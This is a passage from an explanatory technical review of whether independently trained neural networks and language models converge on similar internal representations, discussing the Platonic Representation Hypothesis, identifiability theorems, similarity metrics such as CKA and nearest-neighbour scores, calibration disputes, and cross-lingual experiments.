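The second pressure comes from capacity. Small networks may be unable to represent the best solution, so they end up with different approximations. Larger networks are more likely to reach the optimum, and those that do will converge on the same solution. Huh and colleagues add that when the objectives differ, their optima must be similar for this to happen. The same condition applies when the corpora differ. In the car boot example, the optima differ, and extra capacity might just help each model reproduce patterns specific to its own corpus, which a smaller model would blur. The capacity argument is therefore much stronger for models that share a corpus than for models that don't.

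The third pressure is a bias towards simplicity. Many functions fit the same training data, and neural networks tend to find simple ones. Some of this bias comes from techniques that developers add, such as a penalty on large weights, but some appears without them. Huh and colleagues suggest that it grows stronger as models get larger. Of the three pressures, this is the best candidate for an effect that doesn't depend on the corpus, because it could lead two models to fill the gaps in different corpora in the same way. But it can't remove a difference that helps to lower the loss, such as one model preferring "boot" and another "trunk", where neither preference is simpler than the other.

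Huh and colleagues also mention social causes. Researchers often aim for human-like performance, and available hardware suits some designs better than others. Either could lead people to build similar models, even if training itself did not make models alike.

### A world in which convergence is provable

Huh and colleagues also give a proof for an idealised world made up of a sequence of separate events. Each kind of data records these events one-to-one, so every event has, say, its own word and its own picture. The learner is contrastive, meaning it learns to tell pairs of observations taken close together in time from pairs drawn at random. It assigns each observation $a$ a vector $f(a)$ and scores a pair by the inner product of the two vectors.

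If real and random pairs are equally common, the best score for a pair is the logarithm of the odds that it is real:

$$f(a)\cdot f(b) \;=\; \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of $a$ and $b$. It is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative if less often. Changing the ratio of real to random pairs only adds a constant.

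The following invented table counts 100 real pairs in a world with three events.

| | Rain | Umbrella | Sun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 12 | 10 | 3 | 25 |
| Umbrella | 10 | 12 | 3 | 25 |
| Sun | 3 | 3 | 44 | 50 |

If rain and umbrella occurred independently, they would appear together with probability $0.25\times0.25=0.0625$. They actually do so with probability 0.10, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is $\log(0.10/0.0625)=\log 1.6=0.47$. For rain and sun, it is $\log(0.03/0.125)=\log 0.24=-1.43$. A learner that sees only words and another that sees only pictures have the same table of co-occurrence probabilities, with different labels. At the optimum, their representations have the same inner products, and hence the same pattern of similarity, although the learners have no data in common.

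This result depends on strong assumptions, including the one-to-one code. Suppose the language had a single word, "wet", for both rain and umbrellas. The PMI of "wet" and "sun" would be $\log(0.06/0.25)$, which is again −1.43, but the text learner could no longer tell rain from umbrellas. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that when two kinds of data carry different information, the information they share limits how closely the representations can align. They give the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an example of something hard to photograph.

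The proof also assumes that "different data" means different recordings of the same events, with the same frequencies. This assumption matters more for language models, because two text corpora usually cover different selections of events. In a collection of holiday photographs, many umbrellas are parasols, so rain and umbrella might be paired only 2 times in 100 instead of 10. With the totals unchanged, their PMI would be $\log 0.32=-1.14$, so their association would change from positive to negative. The proof therefore fits photographs and their captions better than it fits the separate text corpora of competing companies.

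Vectors with the required inner products must also exist. A vector's inner product with itself is its squared length. In the table, that would be 0.65 for rain and 0.57 for sun, and vectors that short can't have an inner product of −1.43. Adding the same constant to every entry, for example 1.43, solves the problem and keeps the order of the similarities. Huh and colleagues prove that such a constant exists if the world is smooth enough. They call this condition somewhat strict and think they could relax it.

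The proof covers contrastive learners with ample data and perfect optimisation, and next-token prediction isn't contrastive in this sense. As a check on real data, Huh and colleagues computed an arrangement of colours from neighbouring pixels in photographs. It roughly matched the arrangements in two language models, one of which had learned by predicting missing words. This suggests that the idea extends beyond contrastive learning, although the test involved only 20 colour words.

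The proof also establishes less about reality than the hypothesis's name implies. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes the endpoint as a statistical model of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations can't converge to a statistical model of reality, because such a model isn't a representation. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, allow a more modest reading, in which models may come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. They argue that alignment between models isn't enough to show that the models represent reality. An explanation of similarity needs only the modest reading, which is also all that the PMI argument supports.

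In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer a less idealised account, in which a representation is a weighted sum of the input's attributes plus noise. The attributes depend only on the input, so they are the same for all models. The weights depend on the training data, the objective and the architecture, and the noise shrinks as a model sees more examples. In this account, a shared objective makes models more alike because it gives weight to the same attributes. A shared corpus can do the same, and the theory does not determine which effect is larger.

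### Do the same outputs require the same representations?

Even if two models gave identical answers, they might represent their inputs differently. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that in the ideal case the final representations can differ only in a limited way. A typical language model turns the context $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, its last internal representation, and has another vector $g(y)$ for every token $y$. The inner product $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ is the token's score, or logit, and a normalising step turns the scores into probabilities. In a comparison of two tokens $a$ and $b$, the normalising constant cancels:

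$$\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)} = \big(g(a)-g(b)\big)\cdot f(x).$$

If a second model, with vectors $f'$ and $g'$, gives the same probabilities, then

$$\big(g'(a)-g'(b)\big)\cdot f'(x) = \big(g(a)-g(b)\big)\cdot f(x).$$

Suppose the representations have $M$ dimensions. Choose $M$ pairs of tokens and stack their difference vectors as the columns of two matrices, $L$ for the first model and $L'$ for the second. All $M$ equations together read $L'^{\top}f'(x)=L^{\top}f(x)$. If the matrices are invertible,

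$$f'(x)=\big(L'^{\top}\big)^{-1}L^{\top}f(x)=A\,f(x),$$

with the same matrix $A$ for every context. One model's representation is then a rotated, stretched or sheared copy of the other's. The proof needs enough tokens whose vectors point in different directions. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, easily has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and vectors of no more than a couple of thousand dimensions. The two networks may have different architectures.

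This is called an identifiability result, because a model's outputs determine its representation up to a known ambiguity. It supports the data explanation at least as much as the training-objective explanation. Two ideal models trained on the same corpus would produce the same outputs, so their final representations would match up to that ambiguity. The theorem doesn't apply to ideal models trained on different corpora, because their outputs would differ.

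Roeder and colleagues also tested finite models. In small image networks, similarity after the best linear map increased with the amount of data and the width of the network. Four sizes of GPT-2 were more alike in the last layer, which the theorem covers, than in the three earlier layers tested.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend the theory to earlier layers. There the representations of two ideal models are the same except for a rotation, reflection or shift, and an error that depends on how strongly the later layers distort distances. The paper calls a method statistically identifiable if every run produces the same representation, and structurally identifiable if that representation matches the hidden factors that generated the data. Structural identifiability requires further assumptions about how the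 data arose, so models could agree across runs without having recovered those factors.

All these theorems start from models whose outputs match exactly, which never happens in practice. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that nearly matching outputs aren't enough if KL divergence is the measure of closeness. They construct two models that group inputs into clusters, one for each label, and shuffle the positions of the clusters in the second model. They then lengthen the label vectors, which makes both models more confident. Once each model gives nearly all the probability to the top label, it hardly matters to the KL divergence which labels lie nearby. The representations stay where they were:

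| Length of label vectors | KL divergence between the models | Linear similarity of representations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

A linear similarity of 1 would mean that a linear map turns one representation into the other.

Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar shuffling in real networks that classify small photographs. In one training run the cluster for trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another it lay between cars and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a linear similarity of only 0.55. But the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their outputs weren't close. The example therefore shows that equally good models can have different representations, which is a weaker result than the theorem. The networks also had only two dimensions for ten classes. In a separate experiment on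 synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations.

A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), shows that the guarantee returns if one compares the models' logits instead. Logits register differences among unlikely tokens that KL divergence almost ignores. A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance $d$ if neither model gives any token a probability below some $\tau$:

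$$d^2 \;\le\; \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. Guaranteeing a squared logit distance below 1 would then require a KL divergence under about 0.00000004. Two separately trained language models are unlikely to come close to that. Similar outputs are therefore weak evidence of similar representations, unless something else in training, such as a bias towards simplicity, also pushes the representations together.

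### Equally good models that differ elsewhere

The pressures that Huh and colleagues describe narrow the set of solutions, but several may remain. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Such models can behave very differently on other data.

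Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects others at a rate $\beta$ and stays infectious for $D$ days. Early on, cases grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so early data can determine only this difference. The values $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$ give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do $\beta=0.7$ and $D=2$. Both pairs fit the first weeks equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 4.5%. Neither more early data nor a better optimiser would show which pair is correct.

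D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in practical systems. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a spread of 0.11 percentage points, but the classifiers varied in how well they handled images unlike those in training. They also built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data, choosing different but nearly interchangeable genetic markers for each. The predictors did about equally well on British patients, and a predictor's performance on those patients was only weakly correlated with its performance on non-British patients (a rank correlation of 0.135).

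Language models trained with different seeds can reach similar loss and still make different predictions. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports on models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens with one of eight seeds. Their prediction loss on Wikipedia text was relatively stable, but their accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly, even when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a smaller model varied across seeds with a standard deviation of only about 0.008. Averaging the predictions of several such models still lowered the loss, which it couldn't do if they all made the same predictions. Changing only the data order or only the initial weights gave most of this benefit.

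Sharing data and an objective makes models alike mainly in the situations that come up in training. Behavior that training doesn't determine can depend on chance. Different corpora can leave different behaviors undetermined, which gives models trained on separate data another way to differ.

### How much do models differ when only the seed changes?

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* provides the most detailed measurements of this disagreement. It uses models from *PolyPythias* (2025), which repeated the pretraining of five small Pythia models until each size had ten runs. The seed paper measures the average KL divergence between the next-token predictions of five runs at each size, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on held-out text.

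Agreement between models rises, falls and then, among larger models, rises again during training. For about the first 16 steps, all models give every word nearly the same probability, and little changes. They then become much more alike until about step 256, as they learn how common each word is. From there until about step 2,000 they move sharply apart as they begin to use context. After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again, and the larger they are, the faster this happens. The smallest models don't, and they end training about as far apart as they started.

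The loss falls throughout, so for a while the models move closer to the corpus distribution and further from each other. This is possible because models can improve in different contexts. Two models that assign every token equal probability make identical predictions. If one then learns what tends to follow "the" and the other learns what tends to follow "of", both have improved, but their predictions now differ after both words.

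At the end of training, runs still disagree much more on some tokens than on others. The divergence between runs is only about 0.04 to 0.06 where the next token obviously completes a word, as with "ied" or "'t". It is about 0.41 for tokens in the middle of the ranking, such as "known" and "visual", and exceeds 2 at the top. Runs converge most on function words and less on verbs, and they agree on nouns no more than they did before training. They agree strongly on very predictable tokens, but among the rest, how surprising a token is has little effect on agreement.

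Representations of rare words are among the least consistent across models, and the theory of Bangachev and colleagues offers a reason. If noise falls with the square root of the number of examples, a word that is 100 times as common has a tenth of the noise. To test this, they compared how language models and text-embedding models represent common English words. The models agreed more on more frequent words, in a pattern consistent with the square-root rule. If the theory is right, scarce data would make models differ even if they shared a corpus and an objective.

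The seed study covers small models, and its result shouldn't be applied directly to commercial ones, since disagreement shrinks as models get larger. Izzo's study measures both the distance between runs and their distance from the corpus. For the Pythia model with 70 million parameters, two runs differed from each other more, on average, than a run differed from the corpus counts. For the two larger models in the comparison, the runs were closer to each other than to the counts. Izzo's explanation is that each run learns a common "expected transformer distribution" plus some noise from the training process.

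This is what we would expect if learners fill the gaps in their data in the same way, and it is the best evidence here for a pressure that the corpus alone doesn't explain. But the runs shared an architecture, an optimiser and an objective, any of which could be responsible. They also shared a corpus, so a different corpus might have led them to a different common distribution.

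## Do separately trained models form the same internal representations?

Izzo's runs all followed one recipe. It is harder to tell whether models from different organisations share internal representations, because the 50th number in one model's vector has no particular relation to the 50th number in another's. Reordering the units in a layer, and the outgoing weights to match, doesn't change the function a network computes. Two models' vectors also often differ in length.

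In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with the same architecture on the same photographs, starting from different random weights. All four were right on 58% to 59% of test images. For every unit in one network, they looked for the unit in another whose activations correlated with it most. In the first layer, the best matches had correlations near 1 and the worst only about 0.3. The networks shared many features, but each also had some without a counterpart. Groups of units also tended to cover the same subspace in different ways. If one network uses six units for faces and another uses five, the units can't all be paired one-to-one, even if both groups carry the same information.

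### Comparing patterns of similarity

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, avoid the problem by comparing relations among inputs instead of units. Both models process the same $n$ inputs. Within each model, one measures how similar every input is to every other, and then compares the two tables of similarities. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' vectors, one row per input, with each column shifted to have mean zero. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

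$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of the first model's similarity times the second model's. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Rotating a representation or enlarging it uniformly doesn't change CKA, but stretching it in one direction does. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because, as they prove, a measure that no invertible linear map changes can't distinguish between representations that have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs.

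The mutual nearest-neighbour score, by contrast, ignores how far away an input's neighbours are. Suppose two models represent each of five words by a single number:

| | Oak | Pine | Rose | Car | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Model B | 30 | 40 | 10 | 65 | 60 |

With two neighbours per word ($k=2$), the nearest neighbours of "oak" are "pine" and "rose" in both models, and those of "rose" are "oak" and "pine", so both words score 1. The neighbours of "pine" are "oak" and "rose" in model A but "oak" and "bus" in model B. The models share only one neighbour of "pine", so it scores 0.5. "Car" and "bus" also score 0.5 each, and the average over all five words is 0.7. Unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)=2/4=0.5$ by chance, so 0.7 is only 0.2 above chance.

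The CKA of these models is 0.50, which for single numbers is the squared correlation. Moving the vehicles in model A much further from the plants, to 80 and 81, changes no word's neighbours, so the neighbour score is still 0.7, but CKA rises to 0.74. CKA gives most weight to large divisions, such as the one between plants and vehicles, so two models can score well on it while arranging the plants differently.

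Model stitching is a more practical test. One takes the first $k$ layers of model $f$, adds a simple trainable layer $h$, and continues with the later layers of model $g$:

$$F = g_m\circ\cdots\circ g_{k+1}\circ h\circ f_k\circ\cdots\circ f_1.$$

If the combined model works well, $g$ can use what $f$ computes. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Lenc and Vedaldi joined a network trained on photographs of objects to one trained on photographs of places, and the combined network performed well. The early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones. But because $h$ is trained, success shows only that a simple map can extract what $g$ needs from $f$'s representation.

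### Agreement between images and text

The case for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis rests largely on nearest-neighbour scores. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and data, and found that those solving more tasks on a standard benchmark had more similar representations. To compare vision models with language models, they gave the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions, then checked whether each image's ten nearest neighbours matched those of its caption.

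Better language models agreed more with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. But the score reached only 0.16, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, where chance would give 0.1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also found that more detailed captions raised the score, as expected if missing information were part of the problem.

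Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that 1,024 items are too few. In such a small set, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle, so two models can agree on it for lack of alternatives. With millions of items, the nearest neighbour in a vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it may be a caption about the same make. They kept the original queries and enlarged the set of possible neighbours to 15 million. The score between vision and language models, measured on ten neighbours, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets.

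Agreement between image and text models stays stable if the number of neighbours grows with the set, to 1% of all items. The models therefore agree on broad categories but not on fine detail. More detailed captions increase agreement, but on a set of labelled photographs the gain levelled off at captions of 100 to 250 words, with agreement still well below that between two vision models.

Part of the fall is due to the measure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plato to Aristotle* that an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a set of 15 million than in a set of 1,024, so the larger set tests agreement at a finer scale. They enlarged a set of images from 256 to 16,384 and measured how fast the score fell for different kinds of pairs. At the median rates they report, this 64-fold increase leaves about 9% of the original score for a vision model paired with a language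 model, 42% for two vision models, and 96% for two language models that differ only in their random seed. A finer scale therefore doesn't greatly reduce agreement for every pair, and the steep fall between images and text also reflects a real difference.

The link between a language model's capability and its agreement with vision models is also weaker among newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones. When they measured capability with reasoning and knowledge tests, the newer models no longer followed the original trend, and their agreement with vision models levelled off. The trend partly continued when they used tests closer to next-token prediction.

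Language models agree far more closely. Koepke and colleagues gave six of them descriptions of photographs and compared how each model ranked the similarities among photographs within one category. Correlations between models from different families ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. This comparison is the closest to Patel's puzzle about competing companies, but some of the agreement may come from the text itself, since all six models received identical descriptions.

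### Translating between embedding models

If two models arrange texts in the same pattern, it should be possible to match the patterns without knowing which vectors belong to the same text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for text-embedding models, which are used to score embedding similarity. Their method, vec2vec, learns from two sets of vectors, one from each model. Each set is computed from a million passages, and no passage appears in both.

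The translator maps vectors from both models into a shared space, and from there into either model's own space. A second network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator is trained to make them indistinguishable. This alone could produce plausible vectors for the wrong texts, so training also requires that a vector translated there and back return to where it started, and that translation preserve the similarities between pairs of texts. Removing either requirement stopped the translator from finding the right matches.

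To test the translation, researchers converted a text's vector from one model to the other and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates there came from the same text. The best translations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the correct vector and found the right text every time. But those two models were built on the same pretrained network, BERT, and their vectors also found the right text every time without translation.

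The best test is pairs of models built on different pretrained networks. Matching texts across these pairs almost always failed without translation. With translation, 82% to 100% of matches were correct, and cosine similarities were 0.74 to 0.87. The percentage of correct matches is more informative than cosine similarity. For one pair, a simpler method reached a cosine similarity of 0.85, close to vec2vec's 0.87, but matched essentially none of the texts correctly, while vec2vec matched 95%.

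The shared pattern is less complete on text unlike the questions and Wikipedia passages used to train the translator. On medical records, the translator found between 1% and 60% of the right matches for the same pairs of models. When translating to or from CLIP, a model trained on images together with text, it found between 0% and 72%. The method is also unstable, and the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

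This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because a translator can't find the right texts among thousands unless the two patterns match in detail. Jha and colleagues propose that models with the same objective and the same kind of input converge even if their data and architecture differ. However, they used models as released and did not control how much training text any two shared.

### Does similarity grow with model size?

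Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that raw scores can rise with model size even if nothing about the models converges. One reason is width. In a limited sample, unrelated columns of numbers always show small accidental correlations. CKA adds up their squares, so the total grows with the number of columns. Shi and colleagues give the expected score when the inputs are randomly mismatched:

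$$\mathbb{E}[\text{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}}{n-1},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the effective numbers of directions over which each representation spreads. With 1,024 inputs, two representations that each spread over 100 directions score 0.10 by chance, and two that spread over 300 score 0.29. The chance level for ten nearest neighbours is 0.01 in both cases.

Deeper models can also score higher by chance. Researchers usually don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing a 32-layer model with a 24-layer model produces 768 scores, and the highest of 768 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 100.

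To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues randomly shuffle which caption goes with which image, repeat the whole analysis including the choice of the best layers, and do this many times. They take $\tau$, the score that only 5% of the shuffled analyses exceed, and rescale the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. When similarity was measured by mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, drawn from these results, is that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

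*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important distinction is whether a measure uses distances, rather than whether it is local or global. CKA uses distances and the neighbour score doesn't, so the two differ in more than scale. The paper adds a global measure that compares links instead of distances. It connects all inputs by the shortest possible network of links and counts the links that two models share. After calibration, this agreement also generally grew with capability, while agreement on distances was weak at both scales. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links were between nearest neighbours, so this global measure mostly repeats the local one.

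Shi and colleagues also argue that the calibration can erase a real trend. For example, suppose the best-matching layers score 0.30 in a small model and 0.40 in a large one, and the chance level for these layers is 0.10 in both. Relative to chance, agreement grows from 0.22 to 0.33. But suppose other layers spread over many more directions, and their chance level is 0.20 in the small model and 0.35 in the large one. Because the shuffled analyses also take the highest score across layers, these other layers set $\tau$, and the calibrated score falls from 0.125 to 0.077.

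They tested this in four families of language models. The figures below are average rank correlations between a language model's size and its highest CKA with a vision model:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the chance level. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, calibration didn't reverse the trend in any model family.

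This reopens the question of global convergence but doesn't settle it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Calibrating each pair of layers before picking the highest score also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, which the researchers hadn't predicted, so the invented example can't be the whole explanation. The results also depend on clipping extreme activations before comparing models, as Huh and colleagues do. Without that step, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest neighbours. So even the more robust finding, that agreement on neighbours grows with model size, depends on whether activations are clipped.

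### Why untrained networks look alike

*Convergence Without Understanding* compares 14 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Untrained networks scored as more alike than trained ones, with an average similarity (CKA) of 0.864 compared with 0.612. The paper concludes that models start out similar because they share an architecture, and that training makes them less alike.

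The width effect could explain part of the 0.864, because the paper doesn't calibrate its scores against shuffled inputs. But it can't explain the nearest-neighbour scores, which are also higher for untrained networks (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435) and have a chance level below 0.01. The untrained scores are probably high because an untrained network still preserves information about its input. Two mathematics problems share more words and formatting with each other than with a question about common misconceptions, and random weights don't erase those similarities. Any two networks given the same texts will therefore have some overlap in which texts they represent as similar, even before training.

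So a high score between two language models doesn't by itself show that they learned the same thing. This is less of a problem when comparing images with captions, because a photograph and its caption share no words or pixels. The low scores Huh and colleagues reported may therefore be better evidence of learned agreement than much higher scores between language models.

The figure for trained models is uncertain, though, because elsewhere in the paper their average scores are between 0.83 and 0.90 on groups of the same problems. The paper doesn't explain why the figure beside the untrained baseline is so much lower. If trained models really score about 0.85, training leaves overall similarity roughly unchanged.

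### Similar representations, different answers

Similar outputs don't guarantee similar representations, as the previous section showed, and the converse is also false. For example, suppose two models both represent a request to name a tree as the vector (2.0, 1.9). One uses the first number as its score for "oak" and the second as its score for "pine", and the other does the opposite. The first model prefers "oak" and the second prefers "pine", even though their representations are identical. CKA doesn't measure how later layers use a representation, so it can't detect this difference.

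Small differences can have the same effect. If both models read the numbers in the same way, but the second has the vector (1.9, 2.0), the two vectors are nearly identical by almost any measure. Yet if each model always outputs its highest-scoring answer, the first outputs "oak" and the second "pine". If the models instead choose at random in proportion to their probabilities, the first outputs "oak" about 52% of the time and the second about 48%, which is hard to notice. The rule for choosing an answer can therefore turn a tiny difference in representation into a complete difference in output. It can also hide a large difference in representation if both models score "oak" highest.

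*Convergence Without Understanding* looks for such a gap in real models. It splits each network at the first layer from which a simple classifier can predict, better than chance, whether the model will answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The paper uses this drop as evidence that models can share representations and still reason differently. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the paper also gives an average of 0.917 for deep layers and doesn't reconcile the two figures.

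Pairs of models also had higher CKA on problems they answered differently (0.951) than on those they answered alike (0.906). This is surprising, but the two groups contain different problems and different numbers of them, and either difference can shift CKA. Models' representations were more alike on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830). Mathematics was an exception, with lower similarity on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). The paper suggests that few methods lead to a correct answer in arithmetic, so successful models have to use similar ones, but it didn't test this explanation.

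One study tested whether models use the information they share. A classifier trained to predict from one model's activations whether its answers were correct was right 66% of the time on another model. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the shared signal is weak. Removing the corresponding directions from a model's activations changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of its answers. This kind of agreement is little evidence of whether two models will make the same mistake.

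### Shared data or shared objective?

Most of these comparisons use released models, so they can't separate the effects of training data and training objectives any better than the surveys of outputs could. The comparisons of text-embedding models have the same problem, because those models share a purpose and probably much of their training text.

Comparing a vision model with a language model seems to remove both the shared objective and the shared data, and Huh and colleagues are most interested in this case. DINOv2, the vision model in many of these studies, learns from images without captions and isn't trained to predict the next token. The modest agreement that remains must have some other source. It could be the world that images and texts both describe, but it could also be the web, where people choose what to photograph and write about. Koepke and colleagues would expect overlapping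 internet data to produce agreement on broad categories.

A few older experiments did change the data. Kornblith and colleagues found that image classifiers trained on different datasets had similar early layers but dissimilar later ones, which fits Lenc and Vedaldi's stitching results. General features such as edges seem to depend little on which photographs a model is trained on. But the datasets also had different labels, so the task changed along with the images, and either change could explain the difference in later layers.

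Shi and colleagues isolate the effect of training more cleanly, in models simple enough to analyse. One is a linear autoencoder, which compresses an input into a short vector and then reconstructs it. If the vector is stretched and the reconstruction step is adjusted to compensate, the output stays the same, so the data can't determine how far the vector is stretched. They trained pairs of autoencoders, each on its own sample from the same source. Without a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs agreed on neighbours, distances or CKA within the chosen tolerance, however large the samples. With the penalty, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples. Shi and colleagues count the penalty as part of the training procedure, but it adds a term to the quantity that training minimises, so one could equally call it a change of objective.

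They also compared two contrastive objectives from the same family as the one in Huh and colleagues' proof. They prove that, in an idealised setting with enough data, the two objectives rank all distances in the same order but produce different distances. In simulations with only eight test inputs, no pair of models agreed on the full ranking after 268 million training examples, but 94 of 96 pairs did after 17 billion. In this setting, the data determine which inputs are closer together, and the objective determines by how much. That would produce the pattern Gröger and colleagues describe, in which models agree on neighbours but not on geometry.

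It probably isn't the explanation for vision and language models, however. If their distances differed only in scale and curvature, a smooth rising curve would convert one model's distances into the other's. Shi and colleagues fitted such curves to 136 pairs, and the curves explained almost no more than straight lines did. The theory was also only partly successful for trained image classifiers. It suggested that separate runs would not reliably agree on neighbours without a penalty on large weights, but all 96 pairs did agree when trained on 250,000 images.

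## Do models trained on separate corpora still converge?

Comparisons of released models are hard to interpret because their training corpora overlap. Training each model on a different language removes nearly all of that overlap. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) studied Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on text in a single language. Goldfish models of the same size share an architecture and an objective, next-token prediction, but each has its own corpus and vocabulary.

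### One language per model

The main comparison covers nine languages, including English, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, which gives 36 pairs. Each model has 125 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 megabytes of text. The researchers gave the two models in each pair the same sentences in translation and compared their last layers using CKA, which measures how alike two models' patterns of similarity are. The average score on one test set, FLORES, was 0.78, but it fell to 0.17 when the researchers shuffled one language's sentences so that they no longer matched their translations. Results on three other test sets were almost the same.

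The shuffled score shows how much similarity to expect by chance from networks of this width. Gröger and colleagues found that searching for the best-matching layers inflates similarity scores, but that can't explain the gap here because the layer was fixed. The exact values are less certain, because for a simpler way of averaging the vectors, the paper's main table gives a FLORES average of 0.72, while the 36 scores in its appendix average 0.79.

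Shuffling doesn't rule out superficial similarities. A long sentence usually has a long translation, and both contain the same numbers, so even untrained networks might score above the shuffled level. But similarity rose at every step as the training text grew from 5 to 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes, which suggests that much of it is learned. (The step from 10 to 100 also brought a larger network, but the other two steps didn't.)

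Models trained on related languages were more similar. English and German scored 0.82, while Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64. The difference in syntax between two languages was the strongest of five predictors of similarity, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Models that predicted their own language better were also more alike. Languages with similar syntax are often related and spoken in neighbouring countries, whose people write about many of the same things, so the correlation with syntax doesn't show that grammar drives the convergence. Zhou and colleagues didn't try to separate these influences.

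In samples of 5,000 lines per language from the non-English corpora, at most 0.1% of lines were English. At that rate, a thousand megabytes of text would contain about one megabyte of English, which is less than the smallest training set in the study. Leaked English text is therefore unlikely to account for the result.

A shared training recipe could still explain the similarity. To test this, the researchers compared five models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from different groups, for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. Similarity averaged 0.71 for matched sentences and 0.18 for shuffled ones, although only the Goldfish corpora were checked for stray English. The recipe does seem to matter in the middle of the network. Between two Goldfish models, similarity hardly changes from layer to layer. Between an English Goldfish model and an English Pythia model of similar size, it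 is high in the first and last layers but drops in between.

### Rotating one model's vectors into another's

CKA can show that two patterns match without showing how to turn one into the other. Suppose an English model represents three sentences as (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and a French model represents their translations as (0, 2), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The patterns are identical, but choosing the French vector nearest to each English one gives the wrong translation every time. Rotating the English vectors a quarter turn anticlockwise makes all three match their translations.

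Zhou and colleagues looked for such a turn in 768 dimensions. Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' vectors for the same sentences. The method, called Procrustes alignment, finds the matrix $W$ that solves

$$\min_{W^{\top}W=I}\;\lVert XW-Y\rVert_F^2.$$

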